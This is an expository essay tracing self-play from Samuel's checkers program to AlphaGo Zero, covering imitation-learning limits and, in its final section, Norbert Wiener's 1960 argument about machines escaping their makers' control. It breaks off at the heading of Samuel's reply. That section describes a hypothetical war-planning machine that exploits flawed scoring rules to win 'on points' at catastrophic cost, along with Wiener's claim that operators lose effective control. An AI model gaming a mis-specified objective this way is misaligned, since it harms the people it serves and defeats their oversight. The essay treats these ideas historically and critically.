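# Self-play and the limits of human demonstrations, from Samuel's checkers program to AlphaGo Zero

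## What self-play is, and why copying people has a ceiling

Self-play is a way of training a computer program by having it play against a copy or an earlier version of itself. The program plays many games, the rules determine who won each one, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make more of the moves that led to wins. Arthur Samuel used the method for checkers in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro used it for backgammon around 1990. In 2017 DeepMind used it for Go, and its program AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player without training on any human games. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, which generate their own problems and then try to solve them.

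The usual alternative is to learn from people. A *demonstration* is a record of what a person did in a situation, such as a chess position paired with the move a master played there, or a view of the road paired with the driver's steering angle. *Imitation learning* trains a program to predict and reproduce what the person did. The result is a *policy*, a rule for choosing the program's next move. In behavior cloning, the simplest and most common form of imitation learning, the program works only from the stored records and adjusts its predictions until they match the recorded actions.

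Copying people has advantages. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that showing a robot how to grasp something is often easy when writing a numerical reward for good grasping is hard, and that a program with examples to copy can skip the long stretch of blind trial and error. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, makes clear that doing better than the teacher is usually not the aim.

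### Where copies go wrong

A program that copies people can do badly over a long task even if it is almost always right. For example, good drivers stay in their lane, so records of good driving contain very few views from a car that is half off the road. If the program drifts there, it has few examples to follow, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and to take the car even further from the situations in the records. This is called *compounding errors*.

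Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the copy errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher met, then over T steps it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average, rather than the Tε one might expect. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the average run would contain 0.1 mistakes if a slip didn't affect later steps. If every slip instead made the copy err at every later step, a slip at the first step would mean 100 mistakes, a slip at the second would mean 99, and so on, for an average of about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5.

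Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is to let the copy act and record the situations it gets into. The teacher then says what to do in each one, and the copy is trained again with those answers added to the training data. Mistakes then grow in proportion to T, provided the teacher could recover from the copy's slips within a few steps. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method, but DAgger needs a teacher who is available to answer questions.

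Researchers disagree about how badly errors compound. Foster, Block and Misra proved that if error is measured by how much probability the copy gave to the teacher's action, the number of demonstrations need not grow with the length of the task, so long as the total reward at stake stays fixed and the range of policies under consideration is not too rich. In their experiments, copies of a simulated walker and of an Atari player did no worse on longer runs. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions vary smoothly, as steering angles do, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, although more elaborate policies may avoid this. Moves in a board game are discrete, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) suggests that compounding is milder in that case.

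For chess and Go, the more serious problem is probably that a copy aims at the teacher's move, which may not be the best one. Training by imitation penalizes a brilliant departure from the record just as it penalizes a blunder. The guarantees in this literature likewise bound how far the copy falls short of the teacher, and Foster, Block and Misra stress that their teacher can be any policy, good or bad. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that human data "may impose a ceiling". Their self-taught player beat one trained on human games, even though it predicted human moves less accurately.

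Both problems appear even when the teacher is a machine. *Look-ahead search* means working out possible continuations before moving and judging the positions they lead to. Some chess networks play without it, and the strongest of these learned by copying a search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, observe that the search's preferences are only a noisy guide to the best move for a player that cannot search, and that such a player reaches positions its teacher did not. When the strongest network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. About two thousand steps of self-play raised its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on forced mates in four moves from 77% to 81%, but its playing strength rose slightly at best.

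### How far a copy can pass its teachers

The ceiling for a program that copies people can be higher than the skill of any one of them, because most such programs learn from more than one person. Suppose three teachers each choose between a right move and a wrong one. Each picks the right move 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. A program that plays the majority's choice is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such teachers, it is right 83.7% of the time.

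The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785, with juries in mind, and *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) surveys the many later versions. A majority is more reliable than a single teacher only under certain conditions. If each teacher is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than one teacher. If each is right 70% of the time but all three learned from the same book and go wrong in the same positions, the majority is also right 70% of the time, and the copy gains nothing.

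To score better than its teachers' average, the copy must also play the majority's move almost every time. If 60% of teachers play one move and 40% another, a faithful copy plays the two moves in those proportions, so its average score is the average of theirs. In a language model or similar network, the *temperature* setting controls how strongly the network favors the more probable move. At temperature 1 it picks moves in the proportions it has learned, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most probable one.

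Testing this on real players requires a measure of strength. The usual one is the *Elo rating*, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. A player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average, 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the scale itself is arbitrary, according to the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation. Ratings also don't transfer well from one group of players to another. Miłosz and colleagues mention a chess network that was rated 2895 against people in fast online games and 2299 in a tournament among programs.

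In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game. The games came from the website Lichess, which rates players with Glicko-2, a relative of Elo. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. None received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then rated each network by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three of its weaker settings.

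At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They showed no such gain at temperature 1. The improvement came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that weak players play sensibly for a while and then blunder, each in different places. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players differ less from one another, and in the common positions where they could count moves, the stronger groups did choose more uniformly. They describe a 1000-rated player as resembling a 1500-rated player with noise added, and say the same relationship does not hold between players rated 1500 and 2000.

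Several of the same researchers later studied what else a model can gain from imitating many experts. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on paragraphs by simulated experts about a made-up world. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were spread over many different wrong answers while their correct answers all agreed, so Condorcet's warning about voters who are usually wrong does not apply here. The model also overcame shared misconceptions, as long as experts wrote mostly about what they knew. It had more trouble with questions that required combining facts from two different experts, answering 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a crude shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right.

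In all of these cases, some of the teachers already had the pieces. A vote cannot select a move that nobody plays. A network may give a small probability to a move outside its records, but nothing in the training marks that move as good, and lowering the temperature makes the network even less likely to try it. Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that their result is not evidence of solutions beyond those of human experts, and Abreu and colleagues leave what they call "skill discovery" outside their framework.

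Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitation alone probably cannot reach superhuman ability in many important fields. Both made their careers in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward), so they are partly arguing for their own field. But their reasoning holds up. A learner gets less and less from a fixed set of examples as it improves, so the data must improve too.

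### Playing against oneself

Self-play supplies data of that kind, and it is easiest to understand in a two-player *zero-sum game*, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Besides a policy, the program usually has a *value function*, which estimates how good a position is for the player to move. Since the game is zero-sum, if values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, a position worth v to one player is worth 1 − v to the other.

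From this follows the *minimax* rule for choosing a move: pick the move that leaves you best off after the opponent's best reply. If s is the present position and s′ the position after a move, the rule is

v(s) = the largest value of 1 − v(s′) over all legal moves.

Suppose White can either take a pawn or castle. After the capture, Black has one strong reply, which leaves White at 0.3, and ten weak ones, which leave White at 0.9. After castling, every reply leaves White at 0.5. Minimax chooses castling. In noughts and crosses, a computer can apply minimax to the end of every possible game. Chess and Go have far too many continuations for this, so a program searches some way ahead and uses its value function to judge the positions where it stops. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) counts minimax as a kind of self-play, since one program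 chooses the moves for both sides.

Perfect minimax play on both sides is an example of an *equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes each player's equilibrium policy as a best response to the others' policies. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, giving each option a one-third chance. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. If the game is symmetric, that minimum is breaking even.

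If a program plays a copy of itself and neither side can find an improvement, the two are at equilibrium. This gives self-play a target that depends only on the rules of the game, not on human knowledge. But a program that only learns to beat its latest version may never reach equilibrium, because it can cycle through the same strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors and back.

Playing an opponent of equal strength is a good way to learn. If one side wins 99 games in 100, the result of a game carries about 0.08 bits of information, while the result of an even contest carries a full bit. A program learns little from a much weaker opponent, because bad moves win too, or from a much stronger one, because every move loses. If it plays a copy of itself, its opponent is always its equal, however strong it becomes. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues,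 2017) tested this with simulated bodies in simple contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The players learned to duck, tackle and feint, though none of these was rewarded directly. But when two players trained together, each against the other's newest version, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Choosing opponents at random from older versions worked much better.

### What self-play needs

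Self-play needs rules that a computer can simulate, a way to decide who won, and a way for the program to improve from the games it plays. Silver and Sutton list the games in which programs that had all three matched or surpassed human players, from backgammon to poker and StarCraft. They also concede that the approach did not transfer to open-ended problems, where rewards are many and ill-defined.

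Simulation matters because the method uses so much play. Bansal and colleagues collected 409,600 steps of play for each round of training, which would be slow and expensive with real robots.

The *referee* is whatever decides who won or whether an answer is right. In Go the rules are enough, but elsewhere the referee may be a checking program, a person or another model. It has to judge what one wants the program to do well. When Miłosz and colleagues trained their chess network on puzzles alone, it became the best puzzle-solver in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points in games. A human referee may also bring back the ceiling that self-play was supposed to remove because, as Silver and Sutton argue, a program cannot discover a strategy whose merit its judges fail to see.

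One simple way to improve a player through self-play is to compare the result of each move with what the value function predicted. Miłosz and colleagues compute (1 − v(s′)) − v(s) for each move. If this is positive, the move left the player better off than predicted, and training makes it more probable. If it is negative, training makes the move less probable. Another way is to search ahead from each position and train the policy to copy the search's output. This is also imitation, but the search being copied gets stronger as the policy improves.

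A program in self-play can learn only from the moves it tries. A simulated body that moves at random will almost never win a bout, so Bansal and colleagues rewarded standing and walking for the first 10 to 15% of training and then phased that reward out. Later in training, a program can have the opposite problem and try too few moves. Once the probability of a move falls to zero, the program never plays it again and cannot discover that it was good. When Miłosz and colleagues ran self-play without anything to keep the choice of moves broad, their network ended up playing a single line.

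## Samuel's checkers program, 1952 to 1967

Arthur Samuel, an electrical engineer at IBM, studied machine learning in his spare time. By 1952 he had a checkers program running on the company's 701 computer. In 1955 he finished a version that could learn, and he demonstrated it on television on February 24, 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two ways for such a program to improve. It could store positions it had met, or it could adjust the formula it used to judge positions, mainly by playing against another version of itself.

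In the 1950s a programmer had to specify every step of a method exactly, and Samuel hoped that programs able to learn from experience would remove much of that work. He chose checkers rather than chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on the learning. Each player starts with 12 men, which move diagonally forward and capture by jumping over an opposing piece. A man that reaches the far side of the board becomes a king and can also move backward. Captures are compulsory, and a player who can't move loses.

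Checkers is too large to search completely. Samuel estimated that a full search would consider about 10⁴⁰ moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three billion moves a second. But the game has definite rules and a definite goal, and a player can usually tell who is ahead by counting pieces. Samuel remarked that many problems of economic importance lack such definite rules.

### How the program chose its moves

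To judge a position, the program used a formula that Samuel called the scoring polynomial:

score = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + …

Each x is the program's figure for one feature of the board, such as how many squares it can move to or how many central squares it holds, minus its opponent's figure. It is positive if the program is ahead. Each c is a weight that sets how much the feature counts. Suppose the program can move to three more squares than its opponent but holds one fewer central square, and the weights are 2 and 4. These two terms then add 3 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 2 to the score. The formula is a value function, although its scores are not chances of winning.

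The most important term was piece advantage, in which a king counted for three and a man for two. Samuel designed it so that an even trade of pieces raised the score of the side that was ahead. The program checked separately for the end of the game, when one side has no move left.

The program chose its move by minimax search. Samuel measured search depth in *ply*, where one ply is a move by one side. The program normally looked at least three ply ahead and went further if a capture was pending, because a piece count taken halfway through an exchange is misleading. It never searched beyond 20 ply, and it usually took no more than about 30 seconds per move.

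Minimax also gives the present position a new score, which Samuel called the *backed-up score*. This is the score of the position that, according to the search, the game will reach if both sides play well. It is usually more reliable than the formula's score for the present position, because some of the consequences have already played out in the later position. Both of Samuel's learning methods depend on this difference.

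### Rote learning

In rote learning, the program saved positions from actual play together with their backed-up scores. When a later search reached one of them at its depth limit, the program used the stored score instead of applying the formula. If all searches went three ply deep, the stored score already reflected three more ply, so the new search was in effect six ply deep. The program saved that result too, so a later game could add another three ply.

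For this to work, the program also needed what Samuel called a sense of direction. Two kings almost always beat one, so a program that has stored many such positions finds a winning score wherever it moves. It can then move its kings back and forth without finishing the game. Samuel solved this by shrinking the score a little each time the search passed it back by one ply. If a win is worth 100 and each ply costs 1, a win three ply away scores 97 and a win seven ply away scores 93, so the program takes the faster one. When it is losing, −93 is better than −97, so it delays the loss. Several of Samuel's early attempts at learning failed because he had not dealt with this problem properly.

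Storage was limited, so the program deleted positions that grew too old. It gave every new position an age, added one to the age of every stored position about once every 20 moves, and halved a position's age whenever it used that position.

The program learned from games against itself, games against people (several of them checkers masters), and games from books. It eventually stored about 53,000 positions on magnetic tape. It played very good openings and recognized most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but its middle game hardly improved, because few middle-game positions recur exactly and remembering particular ones is of little use. Samuel rated the program a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions, or more than a million, to play the middle game much better.

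Human play also influenced the formula used in these tests. It had only four terms, and Samuel picked them and their weights by trying several versions on masters' recorded games. For each version he counted the legal moves that it rated below the master's move (L) and above it (H), and computed

C = (L − H)/(L + H).

C is 1 if the formula always rates the master's move highest, and 0 if it rates as many alternatives above that move as below it. The worst version of the formula had a C of 0.2, and the version Samuel adopted had a C of about 0.6.

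### Learning by generalization

Samuel's other method improved the formula itself, so that what the program learned from one position would apply to others. After unsuccessful attempts with a single player taking both sides, he split the program into two players called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its formula after each move, while Beta kept the same formula for the whole game.

If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula for the next game. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark. Three black marks were usually treated as a sign that Alpha's formula was changing in the wrong direction, and the program then set the weight of the formula's most important adjustable term to zero. Samuel compared the search for good weights to looking for the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks. A program that makes only small improvements can get stuck on a lesser peak, and the drastic change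 was meant to move it off.

Alpha could not wait for the result of the game to find out whether its formula was wrong, since it adjusted the formula during play. Instead, at each turn it compared its score for the position it had faced one turn earlier with the backed-up score of its present position. The difference is *delta*:

delta = backed-up score now − score one turn earlier.

If Alpha had scored the earlier position at 10 and the search now gives 16, delta is 6. Samuel took a positive delta as a sign that the earlier score was too low, and that the features in Alpha's favor should have had more weight and those against it less. A negative delta meant the opposite. He wanted the formula to give a position the score that a search would find several moves later. With a perfect formula, the program would in effect always be looking ahead to the end of the game. This is an early version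 of *temporal-difference learning*, in which a program uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one. Tesauro later used this method for backgammon.

Alpha did not add delta to the weights directly. For each term it kept a correlation, C, which recorded how often the sign of that term had matched the sign of delta. (This is a different quantity from the measure of agreement with masters.) After each move that counted, it made one of two changes:

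- if the signs agreed, new C = C − (C − 1)/N
- if they disagreed, new C = C − (C + 1)/N

Suppose a term has a correlation of 0.25 and N is 16. If its sign agrees with delta, its correlation rises to 0.25 + 0.75/16, or about 0.297. If the signs disagree, it falls to 0.25 − 1.25/16, or about 0.172. The fall is larger because a positive correlation means the signs usually agree, so a disagreement is more surprising. If the signs agree 62.5% of the time, the correlation settles at around 0.25.

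N started at 16 for a new term and doubled in steps to a maximum of 256 the longer the term was in use. A new term's correlation could therefore change quickly, but one lucky move could not bring it to 1. Because N stopped at 256, recent games always counted for more than old ones. Alpha doubled the change if delta involved a gain or loss of pieces, and quadrupled it if delta was large enough to mean an almost certain win or loss.

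Finally, the program turned the correlations into weights. Under Samuel's rule, if one term's correlation was at least n times but less than n + 1 times another's, its weight was 2ⁿ times as large. For example, correlations of 0.60 and 0.25 have a ratio of 2.4, so the weights have a ratio of 2², or 4. Correlations of 0.60 and 0.10 have a ratio of 6, so the weights have a ratio of 2⁶, or 64. If a correlation became negative, the sign of the term flipped.

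Samuel's printed weights are spread even more widely than this rule implies. After 42 games of his second series of tests, the leading term had a correlation of 0.45 and a weight of 2¹⁸, while a term with a correlation of 0.10 had a weight of 2⁴. The leading weight was over 16,000 times the other, but the rule would have made it only 16 times the other. The printed exponents are roughly proportional to the correlations. Under both the rule and the printed weights, a few features dominated, and the rest mattered mainly when the players were level on those few.

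Alpha also changed which features it used. Besides piece advantage, it had 38 candidate terms, with 16 in the formula at any time and 22 in reserve. After each move, the term with the weakest correlation received a mark. A term with eight marks went to the back of the reserve list, and the term at the front replaced it. A rejected term typically returned to the formula 176 moves later.

### Two series of tests

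Samuel began the first series with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all with equal weights. Alpha played 28 games against Beta, winning 16 and losing 12. It won three of the first seven games and played extremely poorly. It won six of the next seven but still played rather badly. It won five of the third seven, and during those games some fairly good amateurs tried the program and found it "tricky but beatable". Alpha won only two of the last seven, although by then people were describing the program as a better-than-average player.

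Those last results are consistent with the improvement, because Beta received Alpha's formula whenever Alpha won, so Alpha's opponent got better too. A program's record against itself shows whether its latest changes helped, but measuring its strength requires games against other players.

The learning was also erratic. At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel had already fixed one instability in earlier experiments. Alpha had been comparing its new search score with an old score computed before its latest change of formula, so part of delta came from the change itself. This made the weights swing back and forth, as in an electrical circuit with delayed feedback. Samuel stopped the swings by having Alpha rescore the old position after every change.

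In the 28 games, bad play by the opponent often misled Alpha. If Beta blundered, delta was positive even though Alpha's earlier score had been reasonable, and Alpha credited whatever features happened to be present. Samuel therefore had it make fewer corrections when delta was positive. New terms also entered the formula too often and became dominant on too little evidence, so he had the program add one every 32 moves instead of every eight.

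Alpha also ignored any delta below a certain minimum. A quiet move that prepared an attack produced only a small delta and received no credit, while the position just before the resulting capture received all of it. Deciding which of many moves deserves credit for an outcome is called the *credit assignment* problem. In the revised program, Alpha kept an earlier position as its point of comparison until delta had grown past the minimum, and then corrected the terms that had been important in that position. Samuel said that he had no precise solution and warned that his fix could push the credit too far back.

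He also required a majority of wins before Beta adopted Alpha's formula, since a single win might be luck. In the first 28 games of the new series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and the weights were much steadier. But the two series are not strictly comparable, because Beta now adopted new formulas less often, and for part of the time a programming error prevented it from adopting any. Alpha's better record may therefore be partly due to a weaker opponent. The steadier weights are better evidence that the repairs worked.

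The program that learned by generalization had almost the opposite strengths to the one that learned by rote. Its middle game was good, but its openings were weak and unconventional. After 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a double corner. This win takes many precise moves, and comparing scores a move or two apart gives little guidance.

Samuel's best-known claim is that a computer could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, used the program in 1960 to argue that machines can escape their makers' limitations. But the standard was modest, since Samuel described the programmer as not a very good player in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967). The 1959 paper also reports no match between the program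 and its programmer. The speed is still striking, because games averaged 68 moves, and at 30 seconds a move, ten hours is enough for only about 18 games.

### What people still supplied

The program learned the weights, including whether each feature was good or bad, but not the features themselves. Of the 38 candidate terms, 27 were simple measures that Samuel had programmed, and the rest were combinations of them, such as being ahead in both mobility and control of the center. With four terms for each of the 351 possible pairs of measures, a complete set would have had 1,404 combinations, but Samuel could use only a few at a time.

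Many of the features were loosely related to ideas that expert players use, and Samuel came across some of the others by accident. He tried to define some other expert concepts but could not. He discussed having the program invent its own features, but concluded that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do it. Instead, he included many overlapping features and hoped that they covered everything important. If two positions differ only in ways that no feature measures, the formula gives them the same score however many games the program plays, and only the search can distinguish them.

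People also supplied the goal, through the piece-advantage term. The program could not change this term's weight or drop it from the formula. Samuel pointed out that if he reversed its sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and would get better at it. The program would need no other change, because self-play makes a program better at whatever its scoring favors.

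### What connected the scores to winning

Alpha's corrections made its scores agree with its own later scores, but did not necessarily make them accurate. If a formula gave every position the same score, delta would always be zero and the program would never correct it, even though the formula would be useless for choosing moves.

Samuel noted the problem in a footnote. He wrote that the program might keep only terms that never change and have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. He said the compulsory piece-advantage term prevents this. The term helps, because the piece count changes during a game and usually favors the side that goes on to win, but it doesn't rule the problem out. A side with more pieces usually has more moves as well, so a formula could cancel much of the piece advantage by giving mobility a negative weight. The scores would then be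 consistent but only weakly related to who was winning.

The results of games had some influence, since they decided whether Beta adopted Alpha's formula and whether Alpha got a black mark. But each game gave only one result, while the program corrected Alpha's formula about 20 times during a typical game in the first series. Some results were estimates, because Samuel stopped long games and had a neutral part of the program evaluate which side was ahead.

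The scores that Samuel's program stored came from its searches, so they were not tied to the real results of games. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* instead describes the program as recording whether each position eventually led to a win or a loss. Later self-play programs tie their scores to real results by giving the final position of each game its true value, which corrections then carry back to earlier positions.

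### The game against Robert Nealey

In 1961 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman asked Samuel to contribute to *Computers and Thought*, an early collection of artificial intelligence research, and to include the program's best game. He arranged for the program to play Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut, and in 1962 the program won. IBM's research newsletter called Nealey a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players.

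Nealey was neither, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which quotes a 1997 book by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led development of the champion checkers program Chinook. Nealey won the Connecticut title in 1966, four years after the game, and no recognized master had ever won that event. He did not play in the leading tournaments and seems to have made his name by beating local players. IBM now calls him a "self-described" master.

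Schaeffer used Chinook to check the game. The game was heading for a draw until move 16, when Nealey moved the last man guarding his back row and gave Samuel's program a free king. Chinook needed to look only 11 ply ahead to find a forced win. But on move 25 Samuel's program weakened its own back row, which gave Nealey a chance to draw. He missed it and lost. Neither Samuel nor Nealey was a strong enough player to see the program's mistake. Samuel praised it as a masterstroke in his notes on the game, and Nealey wrote that the machine had played the ending perfectly.

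Nealey and the program played six more games by mail the following year. Nealey won one and drew five. The program's formula had 15 terms at the time. Samuel later had a checkers analyst choose the program's six worst moves, then tried those positions again with different numbers of terms. The program did no better with 20 terms, but with only 10 it played distinctly better in two of the six positions. Samuel suspected that many weak features could sometimes together outweigh an important one.

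The program did badly against the best players. Samuel reported that Walter Hellman, the world champion, beat it in all four games of a match by mail in 1965, though it drew one hurried game in person. The University of Alberta says instead that Hellman and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, each beat the program in four games out of four in 1966. Either way, it was well short of master strength. Nevertheless, many people came to believe that computers had mastered checkers, and researchers largely left the game alone for 25 years. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian agency had refused to fund work on it, an official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game 30 years earlier.

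### Back to the masters' games

Samuel's 1967 paper describes a program that could search much deeper. One reason was *alpha-beta pruning*, which is unrelated to the players Alpha and Beta. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees a score of at least 2. It then considers another move and finds a reply that would bring the score down to −1. It can drop that move at once, because the opponent's other replies can't make the move any better for the program. This pruning never changes the move or score that a full search would produce. Samuel estimated that, with eight moves to consider at every step, a ten-ply search would take over 1,000 hours without pruning and about five minutes with perfect pruning.

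The learning method changed even more. In 1959 Samuel had deliberately avoided having experts teach the program. He refused to give it standard openings, and when it went through games from books, it gave no special weight to the masters' moves. By 1967 he was using imitation learning to train its value function, the formula it used to evaluate positions, on about 250,000 positions from master games. In each position the program rated the legal moves, compared its ratings with the master's move, and adjusted the formula to match the master more often.

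The main attraction was speed. The program could study 300 to 600 moves a minute from recorded games, compared with about one a minute in actual play. It hardly needed to search, because the record already contained the preferred move. It also avoided wasting time on positions that only bad players reach. Instead of guessing from delta which features deserved credit, a method Samuel now called unreliable, it judged them by the masters' moves. Even the program that played Hellman had weights from about 150,000 book moves. Samuel now divided a game into six phases, and in the first, the heaviest weight was for control of the back row, which Nealey had given up in 1962.

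A weighted sum is also limited because each feature has the same weight whatever else is on the board. Control of the back row, for example, may matter a great deal in one kind of position and very little in another. *Signature tables*, first proposed by the MIT graduate student Arnold Griffith, were a way around this. In the simplest version, the program takes a group of five related features and records only whether it is ahead, level or behind in each. The table holds a separate value for each of the 3⁵, or 243, possible combinations.

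To fill the table, the program kept two totals, A and D, for each combination. If a position offered n moves besides the master's, the program added n to A for the combination that the master's move produced, and 1 to D for the combination that each other move produced. The value of a combination was (A − D)/(A + D). For example, if the master's move produced a combination in 10 positions, each with eight other moves available, and rejected moves produced it 20 times, then A is 80, D is 20, and the value is 0.6.

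One table for all the features would have been impossibly large, so Samuel arranged smaller ones in layers. In his main test, 27 features fed nine tables, whose outputs fed three more, which fed one final table. Each phase of the game had its own set of tables. Larger tables allow for more interactions between features, but they take longer to fill. Even after 100,000 book positions, some combinations had never come up, and the program had to estimate their values from related ones.

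Samuel then compared signature tables with the weighted sum, using the measure C of agreement with masters, except that H now also included moves rated equal to the master's. The weighted sum reached 0.26 after about 50,000 book moves and stayed there. The tables scored higher from the start and reached 0.48 after about 175,000 moves. At these scores, the tables rated the master's move above 74% of the alternatives, compared with 63% for the weighted sum. In a separate test of 895 moves, with almost no search, the tables rated the master's move above all others 38% of the time. In another 26% of cases, exactly one other move was rated as high or higher.

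These results show that tables combined the features better than a weighted sum did. Samuel gave both methods the same book moves, so the results don't show whether learning from masters' games worked better than self-play. C doesn't measure playing strength either, since a stronger player can be worse at predicting human moves, as AlphaGo Zero was. A program that copies masters' judgment can in principle surpass them by searching deeper, but Samuel's program didn't surpass them.

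Samuel returned to human examples in large part because computing power was limited. In the first series of self-play games, Alpha adjusted its formula roughly 560 times, at about 20 corrections a game. The signature tables learned from more than 180,000 master moves in about ten hours. Masters' moves were a sensible substitute for self-play because the program had played so few games against itself and its scores were not reliably linked to real wins. But they could not make up for features missing from the program's list, which people had written in full. Samuel had consulted some of the world's best players, who could not put much of what they knew into words. In 1967 he judged that a program able to invent its own features was as far off as it had been in 1959.

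## Wiener and Samuel on whether a machine can exceed its programmer, 1960

Samuel's report that a program could outplay its author soon became evidence in a public argument about the dangers of automation. In December 1959 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener lectured on those dangers to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The journal *Science* printed a version of the lecture in May 1960 and a reply from Samuel in September. Wiener held that machines can go beyond their designers and may be dangerous when they do. Samuel answered that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it.

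### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He wanted to refute the common belief that a machine can't produce anything original, from which many people inferred that its owners can always step in and change what it does.

Wiener's evidence was Samuel's checkers program, which he wrote could clearly beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. Samuel gave a lower figure. Wiener conceded that the program could consider only a fixed list of factors, but people who had played against it reported originality in its tactics and even in how it weighted those factors. He concluded that the people who make such programs do not have completely effective control over them.

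Wiener described the learning a little inaccurately. In his account, the machine reviews finished games and works out which weights are most closely associated with winning, whereas Samuel's program mostly adjusted its weights during play. The difference doesn't affect Wiener's argument, which depends only on the programmer not choosing the final weights.

Wiener accepted that people can perhaps understand any machine they build sooner or later, but they may need years, and the machine may finish its task long before then. The machine only has to be faster than its operator, not more intelligent, for this to matter. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if the brakes work. Wiener also compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he can't feel where his limbs are. An off switch is similarly useless to someone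 who doesn't know when to press it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

If people can't correct a machine in time, they have to give it the right goal at the start. Wiener wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

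The checkers program supports only part of this argument. It shows that a programmer may not foresee what a learning program will do, but it doesn't show that correction comes too late. Samuel's program was slow and regularly printed its leading terms, and Samuel could return it to an earlier state by hand. Losing a game to a program is also very different from losing control of it. Still, understanding did lag behind the play. Decades passed before Schaeffer showed that the program's supposed masterstroke against Nealey was a mistake.

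### The war game

Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from simulated wars, because fighting enough real ones to train it would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change too quickly for the experience to stay useful. In a simulated war, a set of rules determines who has won. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" and sacrificed everything else, including national survival.

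Suppose the rules award three points for every enemy city destroyed and subtract one for every city lost. A policy that keeps the peace scores 0, while one that destroys 10 enemy cities and loses 20 scores 30 − 20 = 10, so training favors the second. The fault is in the scoring rules, and further practice only makes the machine better at exploiting it.

Wiener returned to the example in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion that he finished in 1963. He wrote that the machine would pursue victory even if this meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmed definition of victory included survival. He also doubted that anyone could write the definition well. War games had always lagged behind real wars, and nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so nobody could check the rules against the facts. He compared learning machines to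 the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

Wiener also made a different, weaker argument in the 1960 article. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He argued that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, and that better machines would bring closer the rule of machines that the writer Samuel Butler had predicted in the previous century. This argument is weaker because a slave has wishes that conflict with his master's, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have wishes at all.

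### Samuel's reply

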